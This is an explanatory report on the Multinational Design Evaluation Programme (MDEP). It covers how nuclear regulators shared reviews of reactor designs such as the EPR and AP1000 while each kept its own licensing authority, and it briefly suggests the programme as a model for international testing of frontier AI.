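# Joint review of new nuclear reactor designs under the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, and its use as a model for testing frontier AI

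## How a reactor design is reviewed and where the joint programme fits

The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP) is a forum in which national nuclear regulators share what they learn while they review the same new reactor designs. It began in 2006, with the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development as its secretariat, and had 16 member regulators at its peak. Each country still made its own licensing decisions. The groups that studied the EPR and the AP1000, two large reactors that several countries were considering at the same time, closed in 2021, and a smaller MDEP continues with other designs. The programme is relevant to artificial intelligence because several governments now run institutes that test the same advanced AI models. These institutes must also decide how much technical work they can share while each remains responsible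 for its own decisions.

### What a regulator checks

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms in a chain reaction. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops, because radioactive material left in it continues to decay, and without cooling the fuel can melt and release radioactive substances. Any design must therefore do three things, both in normal operation and after a fault. The safety and security glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists them as control of reactivity (the ability to shut the chain reaction down and keep it down), cooling of radioactive material, and confinement of that material. The applicant must show that the design will do all three, using a body of argument and evidence called the safety case, and the regulator must judge whether the case is good enough.

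Much of a safety case consists of accident analysis. The designer assumes a failure, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water, and calculates how fast the pressure falls, which safety systems start and how hot the fuel gets. The regulator's specialists then check the assumptions and methods, and many also repeat part of the work. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Summary Report on the Licensing Process of New Reactor Applications* (2021), which draws on surveys from 2009 to 2016, found that most countries ran their own confirmatory analyses when they reviewed a plant's instrumentation and control (the sensors, computers and links that run the reactor and trigger its safety systems).

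The analysis cannot assume that all the safety systems work. Under the single failure criterion, a system must still do its job when any one part of it has failed, and designers usually meet this by installing two or more independent sets of the same equipment. Duplication gives much less protection against common-cause failure, in which a single event or fault disables several systems together. For example, having four identical pumps protects a plant if one wears out at random, but hardly helps if the manufacturer built all four from a faulty drawing. The IAEA's glossary lists design and manufacturing errors, maintenance mistakes and natural events among the possible causes. A programming error may also be present in every copy of a program, and the glossary notes that there is no generally recognised way to quantify software reliability. Reviewers must therefore rely on their judgement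 of how the supplier wrote and tested the code.

Defence in depth is the broader answer to failures that nobody predicted. It uses several layers of protection, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails. An IAEA safety report describes five levels. The first is sound design and construction, which prevent abnormal operation. The second is monitoring and protection systems, which catch deviations early. The third is safety systems, which control the accidents that the designers planned for. The fourth is further equipment and procedures for worse accidents, including a melting core, and the fifth limits the harm from a significant release of radioactive material. Physical barriers also separate the radioactive material from the outside world: the fuel itself, the metal cladding around it, the pressurised cooling circuit and the containment building.

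The layers count as separate only if they do not share a weakness, so reviewers spend considerable effort looking for hidden links between them. One example is a link between the computers that run a plant from day to day and those that shut it down in an emergency. Some safety systems protect against a failure of the ordinary controls, so the two should not be able to fail together. Regulators can agree on all of this and still differ over a particular plant. Even the five levels have two accepted interpretations. One places equipment for preventing a core melt in accidents beyond the design basis at level three, and the other places it at level four.

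### Who does what

The vendor designs and sells the reactor. The licensee, usually an electricity company, applies for permission to build and run the plant and remains responsible for its safety, regardless of what the regulator has accepted. One vendor may work with a different licensee in each country. For example, Areva, the French vendor of the EPR, supplied the design to Teollisuuden Voima (TVO) in Finland and to Électricité de France (EDF) in France.

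The regulator reviews and inspects but is supposed to stay out of the design work. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore considers, before accepting a design for assessment, whether the project is so immature that ONR staff would end up helping to design it.

Regulators seldom have all the expertise they need, and many rely on a technical support organisation, whose specialists analyse the applicant's submissions. In some countries this organisation is part of the regulator. France long kept the two separate, with the regulator ASN making decisions and the institute IRSN supplying much of the analysis. A law of May 2024 combined their work in a single authority, ASNR, from 1 January 2025 (ASN, 2024).

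### Four national routes to approval

American law offers more than one way to license a reactor. Under Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, a company first obtains a construction permit and later an operating licence, and it submits the final design with the second application. Part 52, which dates from 1989, allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to settle most of the design before a company applies for a licence. A vendor can seek design certification, which is approval of a standard design independent of any site. An electricity company can then cite the certificate when it applies for a combined licence, which covers construction and, if certain conditions are met, operation.

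According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, an application for certification should contain an "essentially complete" design, with enough information to answer every safety question. The NRC's staff and an independent advisory committee both review the application. The Commission then writes the certified design into its regulations for 15 years, during which it can change the design only on narrow grounds, such as ensuring adequate protection of the public. Before the plant starts up, the licensee must complete a list of inspections, tests and analyses to show that it built the plant the NRC approved. Part 53 of the federal code now provides another route, with its own licences and certifications set out in eCFR's *Subpart H—Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals*.

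In Britain, regulators can examine a design early through a voluntary procedure called the Generic Design Assessment (GDA). The vendor normally asks for it, and the minister responsible for energy has to request it from the regulators. *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes three steps: agreeing the scope, looking for fundamental obstacles, and examining the design in detail by sampling. A full assessment typically covers 22 technical topics, from chemistry to human factors. A successful vendor receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which is valid for ten years but not legally binding. The future operator still needs a site licence, and then ONR's specific permission before starting any construction that matters to nuclear safety.

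In France the government authorises a new plant and the regulator authorises its start-up. The licensee sends ministers an application that includes a preliminary safety report, and a local public inquiry follows (CPDP, *Projet Penly 3*). The regulator reviews the application before ministers decide. A decree of 10 April 2007 authorised EDF to create the EPR at Flamanville in Normandy (cited in ASNR, 2026). Pierre Henriet, a member of parliament, noted in an Assemblée nationale hearing that the regulator allowed the reactor to be commissioned seventeen years later. A French company can also seek an early opinion, as EDF did in 2016 for the safety options of a later EPR model (ASNR, *Avis d'expertise n° 2025-00120 du 3 décembre 2025*, 2025).

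Of the four countries, Finland gives elected politicians the largest role. The government first takes a decision-in-principle, which parliament must ratify and the host municipality can veto. The government also grants the construction and operating licences, based on a safety assessment by the regulator, STUK. Dalton (2019), in *Finland Government Grants Operating Licence For Olkiluoto-3 EPR*, reported that STUK gave the plant a favourable assessment on 25 February 2019 and that the government issued the operating licence on 7 March.

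Differences in timing cause the most trouble for regulators who want to work together. *Focus on EPR's systems* (World Nuclear News, 2009) reports that Britain and the United States require all studies to be complete before construction begins, while Finland and France were already building. The contrast is real but slightly overstated, because the American Part 50 route permits construction on a less detailed design, and ONR leaves some matters for the licensee to resolve later when they depend on the site, the operator or the component manufacturer, though it insists that significant open issues be closed before safety-related construction starts.

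In Finland, by contrast, STUK reviews and approves the detailed design during construction. Discovering a design problem can therefore mean rebuilding finished work there, when it would mean only new drawings in a country that reviews the design before construction. A regulator with a half-built plant also has less time to wait for more evidence than one reviewing an application on paper.

### The EPR and the AP1000

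The EPR is a large pressurised water reactor of French and German origin. In this type of reactor, high-pressure water carries heat from the core to steam generators, where a separate supply of water boils and drives the turbine. The Finnish unit, Olkiluoto 3, has an output of 1,600 megawatts. Areva had two EPRs under construction, at Olkiluoto and Flamanville, when it applied for American certification on 11 December 2007, and two more followed at Taishan in China. The main difference in the American version was that it had to produce electricity at 60 hertz instead of 50. Even so, adapting the design and preparing the 12,000 pages of paperwork cost $200 million and took about 325 engineers, according to World Nuclear News' *Areva puts USEPR before regulators*. The NRC never certified it. Britain accepted its own version in 2012, and EPRs are now under construction there.

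Westinghouse's AP1000 is smaller, at about 1,100 megawatts. Its passive safety systems rely on gravity and other natural forces in an emergency, where older plants need electric pumps. Westinghouse had already obtained certification for a 600-megawatt predecessor, the AP600, and enlarged it with a longer reactor vessel, more fuel and bigger steam generators. The NRC's *Backgrounder on New Nuclear Plant Designs* records the certification of an amended AP1000 in January 2012 and two units now operating at the Vogtle site in Georgia. China has also built the design, and it completed the British assessment in 2017, after a pause of several years. Westinghouse submitted the AP1000 to the NRC long before any customer had firm plans to build one, whereas construction of the EPR had already begun in Europe when that design reached the NRC.

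Both vendors wanted to sell a largely standard product in many countries, but one country's approval had no legal force in another, so each regulator reviewed much the same design separately. In a Nuclear Energy Agency survey, American officials put a design-certification review of instrumentation and control, one of the survey's eleven design areas, at 27,180 hours, or roughly 16 years of work for one person. Finnish officials estimated 20,040 hours for a construction licence, and France gave 11,160. The countries counted different things, so the figures can't be used to compare their efficiency. They do show how much work a review in a vendor's second or third customer country could involve, even when specialists elsewhere had already studied the subject.

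Some of that repetition was unavoidable because the regulators did not all apply the same rules. For control systems, the United States, Canada and Korea used standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, while France and Finland used those of the International Electrotechnical Commission. At the time of the survey, Finnish and American applicants had to submit a cybersecurity plan, whereas France did not review cybersecurity as part of its authorisation. The IAEA's higher-level safety standards are too general to replace national codes. Even a foreign regulator's finding on the right technical question might not satisfy a national legal requirement.

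### MDEP in outline

The idea for the programme came up in 2005, when the American, French and Finnish regulators were already co-operating on the licensing of the EPR. According to MDEP's *Phase 1 Summary Report 2006-2021*, the national regulators of ten countries took part from the early days: Canada, China, Finland, France, Japan, Korea, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and the United Arab Emirates joined in 2012, Sweden and Türkiye in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Argentina in 2017, bringing the total to 16. The IAEA also took part. A Policy Group of the member regulators set the direction, and a Steering Technical Committee supervised the work.

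Most of that work happened in design-specific working groups, each made up of regulators with an interest in one reactor. By 2018 there were six, covering the EPR, the AP1000, the Korean APR1400, the Russian VVER, the Chinese HPR1000 and the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Specialists met in technical expert subgroups on narrower subjects, such as severe accidents or control systems. The groups compared the questions they were asking vendors, shared advance copies of review findings and visited building sites, where they could look at the parts of the plant they had been debating.

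In 2008 MDEP created three further groups to deal with problems common to many designs. One compared the codes for pressure-bearing components, another studied digital control systems, and the third co-ordinated inspections of vendors' factories. In 2015 the Policy Group decided to concentrate on individual designs, and work on the common problems gradually moved to a standing committee of the NEA.

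The programme published two kinds of document. Common positions are non-binding statements of what the participating regulators agree on. Technical reports compare requirements, designs or experience and do not require agreement. MDEP counted 39 common positions and 43 technical reports between 2006 and 2021. Licensing decisions remained with the national regulators. The American, British and Chinese regulators, for example, all belonged to the AP1000 group, but each completed its own assessment and found the design acceptable under its own country's regulations.

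In 2019 the Policy Group decided to end the programme in its existing form because the EPR, AP1000 and APR1400 groups expected to finish their planned work by 2022. All three groups closed in 2021. The VVER and HPR1000 groups continued under a new Management Board. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP)* page, last reviewed in March 2026, lists six participating countries. A new working group needs at least three countries interested in the same reactor.

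## Setting the mandate: from joint approval to joint evaluation

Regulators who want to review a reactor design together must first choose whether to issue one verdict that counts in several countries or to pool the technical work and each reach their own verdict. MDEP takes the second approach, but it grew out of an American proposal with "approval" in its name, and the regulators took almost three years to settle what they were willing to do jointly.

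### The American proposal of 2005

Nils Diaz, then chairman of the NRC, described the idea in a white paper of 24 May 2005 entitled *Multinational Design Approval for New Nuclear Power Plants*. Two months later, in *Multinational Design Approval Program (MDAP), Stage 1*, Diaz (2005) asked the other three commissioners to begin the first of three stages. The NRC expected to review the EPR, a Canadian heavy-water reactor and a new General Electric design. French, German and Finnish regulators had already studied the EPR for several years, and Diaz wanted to use what they knew. NRC staff had exchanged research with foreign colleagues during earlier reviews, so the first stage mostly formalized an existing practice.

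Diaz asked for only two extra full-time staff in the 2006 fiscal year. He thought co-operation would probably produce a net saving in later years, though the memo gives no figure. Foreign regulators would act as expert consultants, much like the contractors the NRC already hired. NRC staff would consider their technical advice but remain responsible for every recommendation and decision. The American certification procedure would not change.

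The later stages went much further than Stage 1. Diaz (2005), in *Multinational Design Approval Program for New Nuclear Power Plants*, a set of slides from September, planned to start Stage 2 once Stage 1 had run for a year. The participating countries would converge on acceptable engineering codes and quality-assurance rules, and recognise each other's oversight of component factories. Diaz thought they could also achieve a substantial degree of "multinational acceptance of safety-approved designs". Stage 3 concerned Generation IV reactors, which researchers were developing to follow designs such as the EPR. These would reach the market in the "signatory nations" already approved and multinationally accepted. The term "signatory nations" suggests that Diaz had a formal agreement between governments in mind.

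Even under this plan, national regulators would decide whether a particular plant could go ahead at a particular site, and there would be no international licence. "Approval" meant a verdict on the design that each country could use in its own decision, much as American licence applicants cite a design certificate. For that verdict to be credible, the countries would have had to agree on basic safety requirements, on what an application should contain and on how thoroughly a regulator should document its findings. Diaz also wanted reviews of a quality at least equal to American standards, which other regulators might reasonably have read as an American claim to set the benchmark.

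### The other commissioners' doubts

Jeffrey Merrifield and Gregory Jaczko, two of the other commissioners, voted for Stage 1 but doubted that a foreign regulator could be treated like a contractor. In comments attached to Diaz's memo, Merrifield pointed out that the NRC can direct a contractor's work, disregard a poor report or cancel the contract. It has no such power over another government's safety authority, and rejecting that authority's work could cause offence. He therefore wanted the staff to review all foreign contributions in the same way and, as far as possible, to keep confidential how heavily they relied on each. He also asked for consultation with vendors, public interest groups and the Departments of State and Energy. Jaczko shared these concerns and insisted that any co-operation take place under the NRC's existing international agreements.

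The Commission approved Stage 1 on 8 September 2005. *COMNJD-05-0006* (Vietti-Cook, 2005), the secretary's instructions to the staff, keeps Diaz's phrase "expert consultants" but leaves out the comparison with contractors. The staff had to evaluate foreign advice in detail before using it, which limits the possible saving because checking a colleague's analysis properly also takes time. The commissioners reserved Stage 2 for a separate decision.

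At first the NRC helped the Finnish regulator STUK, the reverse of what Diaz had described, because Finland was already building an EPR and the NRC had not yet received Areva's application. In a letter to André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator ASN, the NRC (2007) explained that STUK had sent it the licensee's documents on the EPR's main control room. American specialists read them and sent back questions for STUK to consider in its own review. The NRC expected STUK to do the same for the American version later. The two regulators also planned to share design information on fire protection and on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are. Each remained "solely responsible" for the review in its own country.

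### How "approval" became "evaluation"

Ten countries and the IAEA met in June 2006 to plan a wider programme and approved its terms of reference that September. The name changed at about the same time. An NRC staff paper of 1 September 2006 still has "Multinational Design Approval Program" in its title, but by 9 November the NEA (2006) had announced its support for a Multinational Design Evaluation Programme.

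In the NEA's proceedings of a 2017 conference in London, Lacoste's account expands MDAP as "Multinational Design Assessment Programme". The American documents of 2005 and 2006 consistently use "Approval", and they are better evidence than a summary of a speech given over a decade later. Lacoste may have described the early programme by what it later became. The proceedings also date the change from MDAP to MDEP to 2009. The regulators made the programme long-term that year, but they had been using the new name since 2006.

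The aims had changed along with the title. The NEA's announcement no longer included Diaz's proposal that countries accept designs approved elsewhere. Stage 1 now meant using technical data from one country's certification in another's. Stage 2 would identify common practices and regulations, which might eventually lead codes, standards and safety goals to converge. Stage 3 would apply the lessons to licensing Generation IV reactors.

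A one-year pilot project begun in autumn 2006 tested whether even convergence was realistic. One working group compared how the ten countries license reactors, what their design reviews cover and which safety goals they set. That was far too much to study in a year, so the group concentrated on three sample topics: severe accidents, emergency core cooling and digital control systems. For each, it looked at what vendors, electricity companies and regulators actually did. A second group studied how regulators oversee the manufacture of components.

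Reyes (2007), in *Multinational Design Evaluation Program*, told the NRC's commissioners that the pilot had shown a significant benefit in working together. But the committee in charge had concluded that harmonising regulatory requirements was "not feasible in the short term", meaning for the designs then under review. It recommended starting with practices, such as how regulators carry out inspections or examine control systems, in the hope that common requirements would follow. It also recommended merging the three stages into a single programme. The American, French and Finnish work on the EPR could become one working group, and Generation IV reactors could have another if needed.

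The committee proposed ten activities, including a multinational programme of factory inspections, comparisons of technical codes and safety goals, a legal framework for exchanging information, a system for sharing construction experience and an electronic library. Regulators could begin most of this without changing their national rules, and the work cost little. Reyes put the NRC's contribution at the equivalent of 2.7 full-time staff and $100,000 in the 2008 fiscal year, rising to 3.9 staff in 2009. American staff would join only the reviews and inspections they already planned to carry out.

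The heads of the ten regulators met in Paris in March 2008 and agreed to start the new programme, according to the NEA's *Nuclear safety initiative enters new phase* (2008). They first gave it two years. On 12 March 2009 they extended it to at least five years because they expected convergence to take much longer than the original mandate allowed.

### Who ran the programme and who could join

The regulators governed MDEP themselves. According to the NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme 2008 Annual Report* (2009), the heads of the member organisations made up the Policy Group, which monitored progress and decided who could join. Senior staff from each regulator sat on the Steering Technical Committee with a representative of the IAEA. The committee chose the subjects, set up working groups, approved technical papers and wrote the procedures for handling shared information. Lacoste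 was the first chairman of the Policy Group, and the NRC chaired the committee during the pilot.

Each working group's chair came from a participating regulator or its technical support organisation, often in the vendor's home country. In 2017 ASN chaired the EPR group, the NRC chaired the AP1000 group and the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety chaired the group on the Korean APR1400. One exception was the group on the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Britain's ONR chaired. Choosing the home regulator made sense because it had usually known the design longest, but it also put a regulator with an approval to defend in charge of the discussion.

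Membership was open only to regulators in countries that had committed to building new reactors or had firm plans to do so. Every member therefore had a review or construction project to discuss and a practical reason to answer the others' questions. A regulator whose government or electricity companies were still exploring a design could attend a working group as an observer, provided the group controlled the observer's access to confidential material. The NEA regarded observer status as a temporary step towards full participation.

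The first annual report also restricted the two governing bodies to "mature, experienced" authorities. The NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Annual Report April 2015-April 2016* (2016) omits those words from the equivalent rule. By then the members included the United Arab Emirates and Türkiye, neither of which had yet operated a nuclear power plant. The rule kept the requirement for firm building plans, which still applied after a 2022 reform replaced the two governing bodies with a single Management Board.

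### What the regulators shared and what they kept

The division of work followed the list that Diaz had drawn up in 2005 quite closely, even though the larger plan had gone.

| Subject | What regulators shared | What each country kept |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Applicants' documents, questions to vendors, independent analyses, review findings | The verdict on safety and the licence |
| Technical rules | Comparisons of codes and safety goals, common positions | Legally binding requirements |
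| Factories and building sites | Inspection findings, construction and commissioning experience | Enforcement and acceptance of the finished plant |
| Site and environment | Little, since these depend on the place | Siting decisions and environmental assessment |
| Liability | Nothing | National law and international conventions |

The working groups negotiated common positions, which the steering committee then reviewed. Members could also warn each other about developments before making them public. This was useful when a problem at one construction site was likely to prompt questions about reactors of the same design elsewhere.

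Liability was one reason the distinction between joint approval and joint evaluation mattered. Diaz noted that in countries belonging to the Paris or Vienna Convention, two treaties on compensation for nuclear accidents, the plant's owner or operator was clearly responsible. For countries outside both treaties, Diaz thought agreements attached to the programme might settle the matter. Exchanging technical advice required no such agreements, but a joint approval would have raised the question of who was responsible for a mistake in it.

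In nearly every account of MDEP, the NEA repeated that national regulators kept "sovereign authority" over licensing and regulatory decisions. At first this was mainly a reassurance. By the NEA's *MDEP Annual Report 2009*, it had become an aim, and every activity was meant to improve each regulator's ability to make its own safety decisions.

### The case for keeping decisions national

The sharpest argument over the mandate was inside the NRC, shortly before the regulators met in October 2007 to discuss the pilot. Jaczko (2007), in *Multinational Design Evaluation Program (MDEP) Stage 2 Conclusions and Recommendations*, urged the other commissioners to reject the draft American position. Jaczko objected on legal grounds that the NRC writes its regulations through a public procedure to carry out laws passed by Congress, an "inherently sovereign responsibility" that should not rest on what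 other countries do. Jaczko also argued that an international code would be very hard to write, would cause disputes over liability, confidential information and intellectual property, and would probably add little, if anything, to safety.

Two further objections were political. The first was that a country new to nuclear power might adopt an MDEP approval instead of doing the slow work of building a competent regulator. The second was that common codes would make reactors cheaper to sell abroad, and helping vendors was the Department of Energy's job, not a safety regulator's.

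The other two commissioners then in office voted against Jaczko. Dale Klein, who had succeeded Diaz as chairman, wrote in comments on Jaczko's memo that he found it "astonishing" that anyone would suggest the NRC was trying to help vendors. Peter Lyons argued that countries had long developed safety standards together, and that sharing experience spared each of them from having to discover everything independently. He added that component manufacturing was becoming more international, so the programme might improve quality control in foreign factories that supplied American plants. Lyons agreed that countries new to nuclear power needed strong regulators but did not think MDEP would weaken them.

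Jaczko lost the vote but got part of what was requested in the memo. On 5 October the Commission told its staff that it would not authorise any work based on the pilot until it had seen specific proposals, with their expected benefits and costs. Reyes's paper, written in reply, also supported Jaczko's warning that common requirements would be difficult, since the steering committee had concluded that they were not achievable for the time being. The worry about newcomers applied much less to MDEP as it emerged, because it issued no approvals for anyone to copy.

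### The industry's case for mutual acceptance

Vendors still wanted something closer to Diaz's later stages. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, has a working group called Cooperation in Reactor Design Evaluation and Licensing (CORDEL), which argues for mutual acceptance of design approvals. Under this system, a regulator would accept a competent foreign authority's approval of a design instead of repeating the whole review.

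The cost of Areva's American application shows the commercial attraction, but the industry also has a safety argument. At the 2017 conference Agneta Rising, the association's director general, described harmonised requirements and standard designs as crucial for both safety and efficient delivery. If every regulator asks for its own modifications, plants with the same design name gradually diverge, and a fault found in one is a less reliable guide to the others. Lyons had predicted in 2007 that people would come to see a design built to international standards as exceptionally high in quality.

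Regulators were not already applying the same tests, which made mutual acceptance harder. Participants at the NEA's conference explained that one provision of a technical code often depends on several others, so a regulator cannot safely adopt only the convenient parts of a foreign code. Codes also refer to other national standards and reflect the working habits of local industry. Most participants preferred to understand the differences between codes and reduce them where they could, rather than create a single worldwide code.

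CORDEL's specialists had been working at that level too. They had compared how countries qualify welding procedures and proposed a common way to certify the people who examine components for hidden defects without damaging them. They were also trying to align some of the rules for calculating how metal parts behave under stress.

By the end of the programme's first phase in 2021, the NEA had concluded that regulators should not aim for identical requirements but could make gradual progress in particular areas. The NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Terms of Reference* (2022) accordingly define harmonisation as bringing requirements to the point where they "do not contradict each other and reflect a similar view of safety". Two regulators can meet that definition and still reach different decisions from the same evidence about the same reactor.

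## Sharing confidential design information

MDEP's members often started with different evidence. Much of what a regulator knows about a new reactor comes from the vendor's drawings, calculations and test results, which the vendor submits to win approval in one country. Many of these are proprietary, meaning they are commercial secrets that the owner shows only to named parties. A foreign regulator could read them only if the owner agreed and national law and export rules allowed it.

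### The library and the confidentiality protocol

The NEA keeps the programme's documents in the MDEP Library, a password-protected website. MDEP's *Annual Report Covering Activities from July 2024 to June 2025* (2026) describes two levels of access. Every member can open the general area, and each working group has a restricted area for its member regulators. Hungary's regulator, for example, belongs to the VVER group but not the HPR1000 group, so it can open only the VVER group's restricted files. The library holds records of working-group meetings, slides and papers from the discussions, research, and the regulators' own confirmatory analyses, which most regulators were willing to share with each other.

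The terms of reference that the NEA published in 2022 include a protocol for sharing confidential documents. A regulator that shares a vendor's calculation with another regulator must first satisfy its own country's rules. It then marks the document "PROPRIETARY INFORMATION", because the protocol covers only trade secrets that the sender has identified as such. The protocol does not cover information that is already public, or that the receiving regulator already knew, obtained lawfully elsewhere or worked out for itself.

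The sender can share the document only with working groups that need it for a particular task. The receiving regulator may show it to staff who need to know, including specialists at its technical support organisation, and must tell them about the restrictions. It may not pass the document to anyone else without the sender's consent. If its own law forces it to release the document, it must warn the sender beforehand, and the protocol encourages it to use any available legal exemption. A regulator that cannot keep to the limits on use must tell the sender, who then decides whether to share the document. These duties continue after a country leaves MDEP.

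The protocol also lets the receiving regulator use the document only for MDEP's programme of work. Read strictly, this would prevent the regulator from relying on a foreign vendor's confidential information in its own licensing decisions, even though the purpose of the exchange was to improve those decisions. A reviewer could still learn from the document what to ask for, and then request the equivalent from the applicant.

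Only regulators are parties to the protocol. It requires consent only from the regulator that sent the document, and it sets no penalty for a breach. A vendor therefore had to trust its own regulator to choose the recipients carefully, and trust the recipients to keep their word. The protocol calls bilateral agreements between governments the most efficient basis for exchanging secrets, but notes that some members had none.

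A separate communications protocol covers the early warnings that members give each other before news becomes public. Most of the information they exchange may be neither secret nor sensitive, but it is generally meant only for the participating regulators.

The library remained after the groups that filled it had ended, so MDEP also needed rules for requests from outsiders. At its last meeting, on 14 December 2021, the Policy Group put the NEA in charge of requests from countries outside the programme. The NEA can decide whether to share ordinary material, but for proprietary material it must either ask the originating country for permission or refer the requester to that country. It also reports such requests to its standing committee on nuclear regulation. Regulators that have left MDEP keep their access to the library.

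### Why documents did not travel

These rules could not make an owner or a government release a document. In its summary of the first phase, MDEP acknowledged that the terms for sharing information varied between member countries, and that regulators had to consider export licences and commercial interests. Two regulators in the same working group could therefore be allowed to share different information.

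Export controls apply to knowledge as well as hardware. According to the NRC, the US Department of Energy regulates exports of reactor technology, while the NRC licenses exports of nuclear equipment and material. An American vendor that wants to explain its technology to a foreign regulator must therefore follow rules that its own safety regulator does not administer. General marketing material and other public information are exempt but of little use to a design reviewer. Conference slides on the NEA's website list export-controlled and proprietary information among the difficulties faced by the group that reviewed the Korean APR1400, because it limited both the scope of the work and what the group could write.

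Vendors and licensees also worried about the library because so many members could use it. MDEP responded that only participating regulators had access, and that every vendor and licensee should understand this. That may not have reassured a company whose competitor was based in another member country, since MDEP included the home regulators of French, American, Korean, Russian and Chinese vendors, all of which were trying to sell reactors abroad. Even regulators in the programme had to be careful with each other. MDEP's *AP1000WG Programme Plan 2020-2021* (2021) lists regulators outside the AP1000 group among those its members might consult, but warns members "NOT to share proprietary or sensitive info inappropriately".

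According to MDEP's *EPR Working Group Closure Report* (2021), licensees could not give their national regulators information about EPR projects in other countries. The Finnish regulator, for instance, could not rely on its licensee, TVO, for news of the work at Flamanville. MDEP worked well here because the regulators could ask each other. The EPR group also met close to the construction sites, where its members could question foreign licensees in person. The group described this as both a challenge and a success.

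Detailed design information was harder to obtain. The closure report concludes that the EPR group reached its goal of better information sharing "only partially", because all the member countries classed some of the information as proprietary or confidential. It says that sending such material to other regulators "proved too difficult even within the MDEP framework", which limited some activities and slowed the work. This passage repeats, almost word for word, a report that the group's risk analysis specialists wrote four years earlier. The evidence for the conclusion is therefore stronger for risk analysis than for the group's other work.

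### The comparison of EPR risk studies

The specialists belonged to a technical expert subgroup on probabilistic safety analysis, another name for probabilistic risk assessment. An analyst lists the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power from the grid, and estimates how often each will occur. The analyst then works out which further failures would have to follow for the core to be damaged, and how likely they are. For each starting event,

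contribution to core damage frequency = frequency of the event × probability that it leads to core damage.

The total is the sum of the contributions from each event. If an event occurs once in 100 years and has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage, it contributes one chance in 100 million per year. Two plants can have similar totals for quite different reasons, so a reviewer learns little from comparing totals and needs to see the failure rates, the assumptions about what operators will do, and the combinations of failures that lead to core damage in the model.

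Much of that material is commercially valuable, and some of it could presumably help a saboteur. MDEP's *Limited Comparison of EPR Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2017) says that a thorough comparison would need practically all the documents and computer models behind each study, and the main reference documents. In some member countries, most of this information was proprietary or confidential. The subgroup could only partly use the library to store and share its files.

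The subgroup settled for a smaller exercise, in which specialists from Finland, France, Britain and the United States compared four starting events: a medium-sized leak of reactor coolant, a loss of power from the grid, a burst tube in a steam generator and a failure of the systems that cool other equipment. They chose these events to test a wide range of safety functions. The subgroup later added China's Taishan plant to the sections on control systems, ventilation and the cooling of the spent fuel pool.

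The gaps are visible in the published work. *Insights from PSA Comparison in Evaluation of EPR Designs* (Julin, Lehto and colleagues, 2014), a conference paper by members of the subgroup, gives French and American frequencies for three kinds of cooling failure but marks the British figures "Not published". Two of its authors worked for the British regulator, so the subgroup may have seen numbers that it could not print. The paper also says there was too little information to compare the cooling failures in more detail. Lack of information is also why the 2017 report does not describe the control and ventilation systems in the American EPR in detail. But confidentiality may not explain every gap. Areva had asked the NRC to suspend its review in 2015, the NRC had left the group in 2016, and the British ventilation design was still changing.

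The subgroup made more progress by approaching the owners of the information. It met several times with the EPR Owners and Operators Group, which brought together the vendors and their customers, and invited them to explain selected topics. With their approval, it could use some of the detailed risk data in its comparison. The vendors also gave the subgroup information directly on differences between the plants, including some at Taishan. MDEP states that the subgroup could not have completed the comparison without the companies' help.

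This was a practical solution, but it let the companies control what the regulators could compare. In a national review, a regulator can withhold approval until the applicant produces a document. MDEP had no application to approve, so it had no comparable leverage. The subgroup could establish that the overall risk estimates broadly agreed and could explain most of the differences it found. But it generally lacked the information to decide which country's method was best, which is what a regulator deciding whether to change its own approach would most want to know.

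The work was also slow. Most of the risk studies that the subgroup used dated from 2010 or 2011, and it published its full report in late 2017. The subgroup acknowledged in the report that the comparison no longer reflected the latest designs and models. It suggested further comparing the treatment of control systems and human error, at a level general enough to protect confidential details.

### Industry in the meetings

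Other groups also heard directly from the companies. Westinghouse spoke to the AP1000 group in Ottawa in July 2012 about lessons from the 2011 Fukushima accident. According to MDEP's *AP1000 Working Group Closure Report* (2021), the group invited the company to every later meeting. At these meetings, Westinghouse answered questions about the reactor's coolant pumps and explosively operated valves, among other things. The designer could give several regulators the same explanation at once, without the regulators having to share confidential files with each other.

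The owners' group for the EPR held workshops with the regulators on commissioning tests and early operation, and commented on the common positions and technical reports. In the current programme, the VVER group invites the Russian state company Rosatom and its design organisations to meetings and subgroups. About 100 people from regulators, companies and international organisations attended the group's workshop in Budapest in April 2025.

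This help left the regulators with less privacy. In its review of the first phase, MDEP warned that the presence of industry representatives changes a discussion and can "stifle discussion between regulators", although it also called their involvement crucial for some subjects. A reviewer who doubts part of a design may want to discuss the doubt with foreign colleagues before the vendor hears it. A regulator may also be reluctant to admit, in front of a company it oversees, that its own analysis is incomplete. MDEP gives no example of a discussion being stifled, so it is unknown how often this happened.

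Under the current rules, companies are invited only to selected parts of meetings, so that the regulators have time on their own. This depends on a well-chosen agenda, because the regulators may lack facts they need if the companies leave too early, and may keep their doubts to themselves if the companies stay too long.

### What outsiders cannot read

All the common positions from the first phase are public, but MDEP's list marks six of the 43 technical reports as restricted at the request of members.

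| Subject of the restricted report | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers between the American and Chinese regulators on the AP1000 | AP1000 group |
| Comparison of Advanced Boiling Water Reactor designs | That reactor's group |
| Explanation of the main differences between those designs | All MDEP members |
| Regulators' positions on severe accidents in those designs | That reactor's group |
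| Inspection of Areva's Creusot Forge factory | Vendor inspection group |
| Inspection of the Spanish manufacturer ENSA | Vendor inspection group |

Three more reports have no public link, although the list does not mark them as restricted. Two are about the EPR, including one on its control systems. The third sets out criteria for factory inspections, which also appear in a public common position. The same summary gives a total of eight technical reports for the APR1400 group but lists only five, so an outsider cannot be sure how many exist.

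Some restrictions probably protect trade secrets, but members could withhold a report from the public for other reasons. Several documents from the American and Chinese regulators' questions and answers are in the NRC's public database. A reader who collected them still could not follow the whole conversation, because the papers that the two regulators exchanged in MDEP meetings would be missing.

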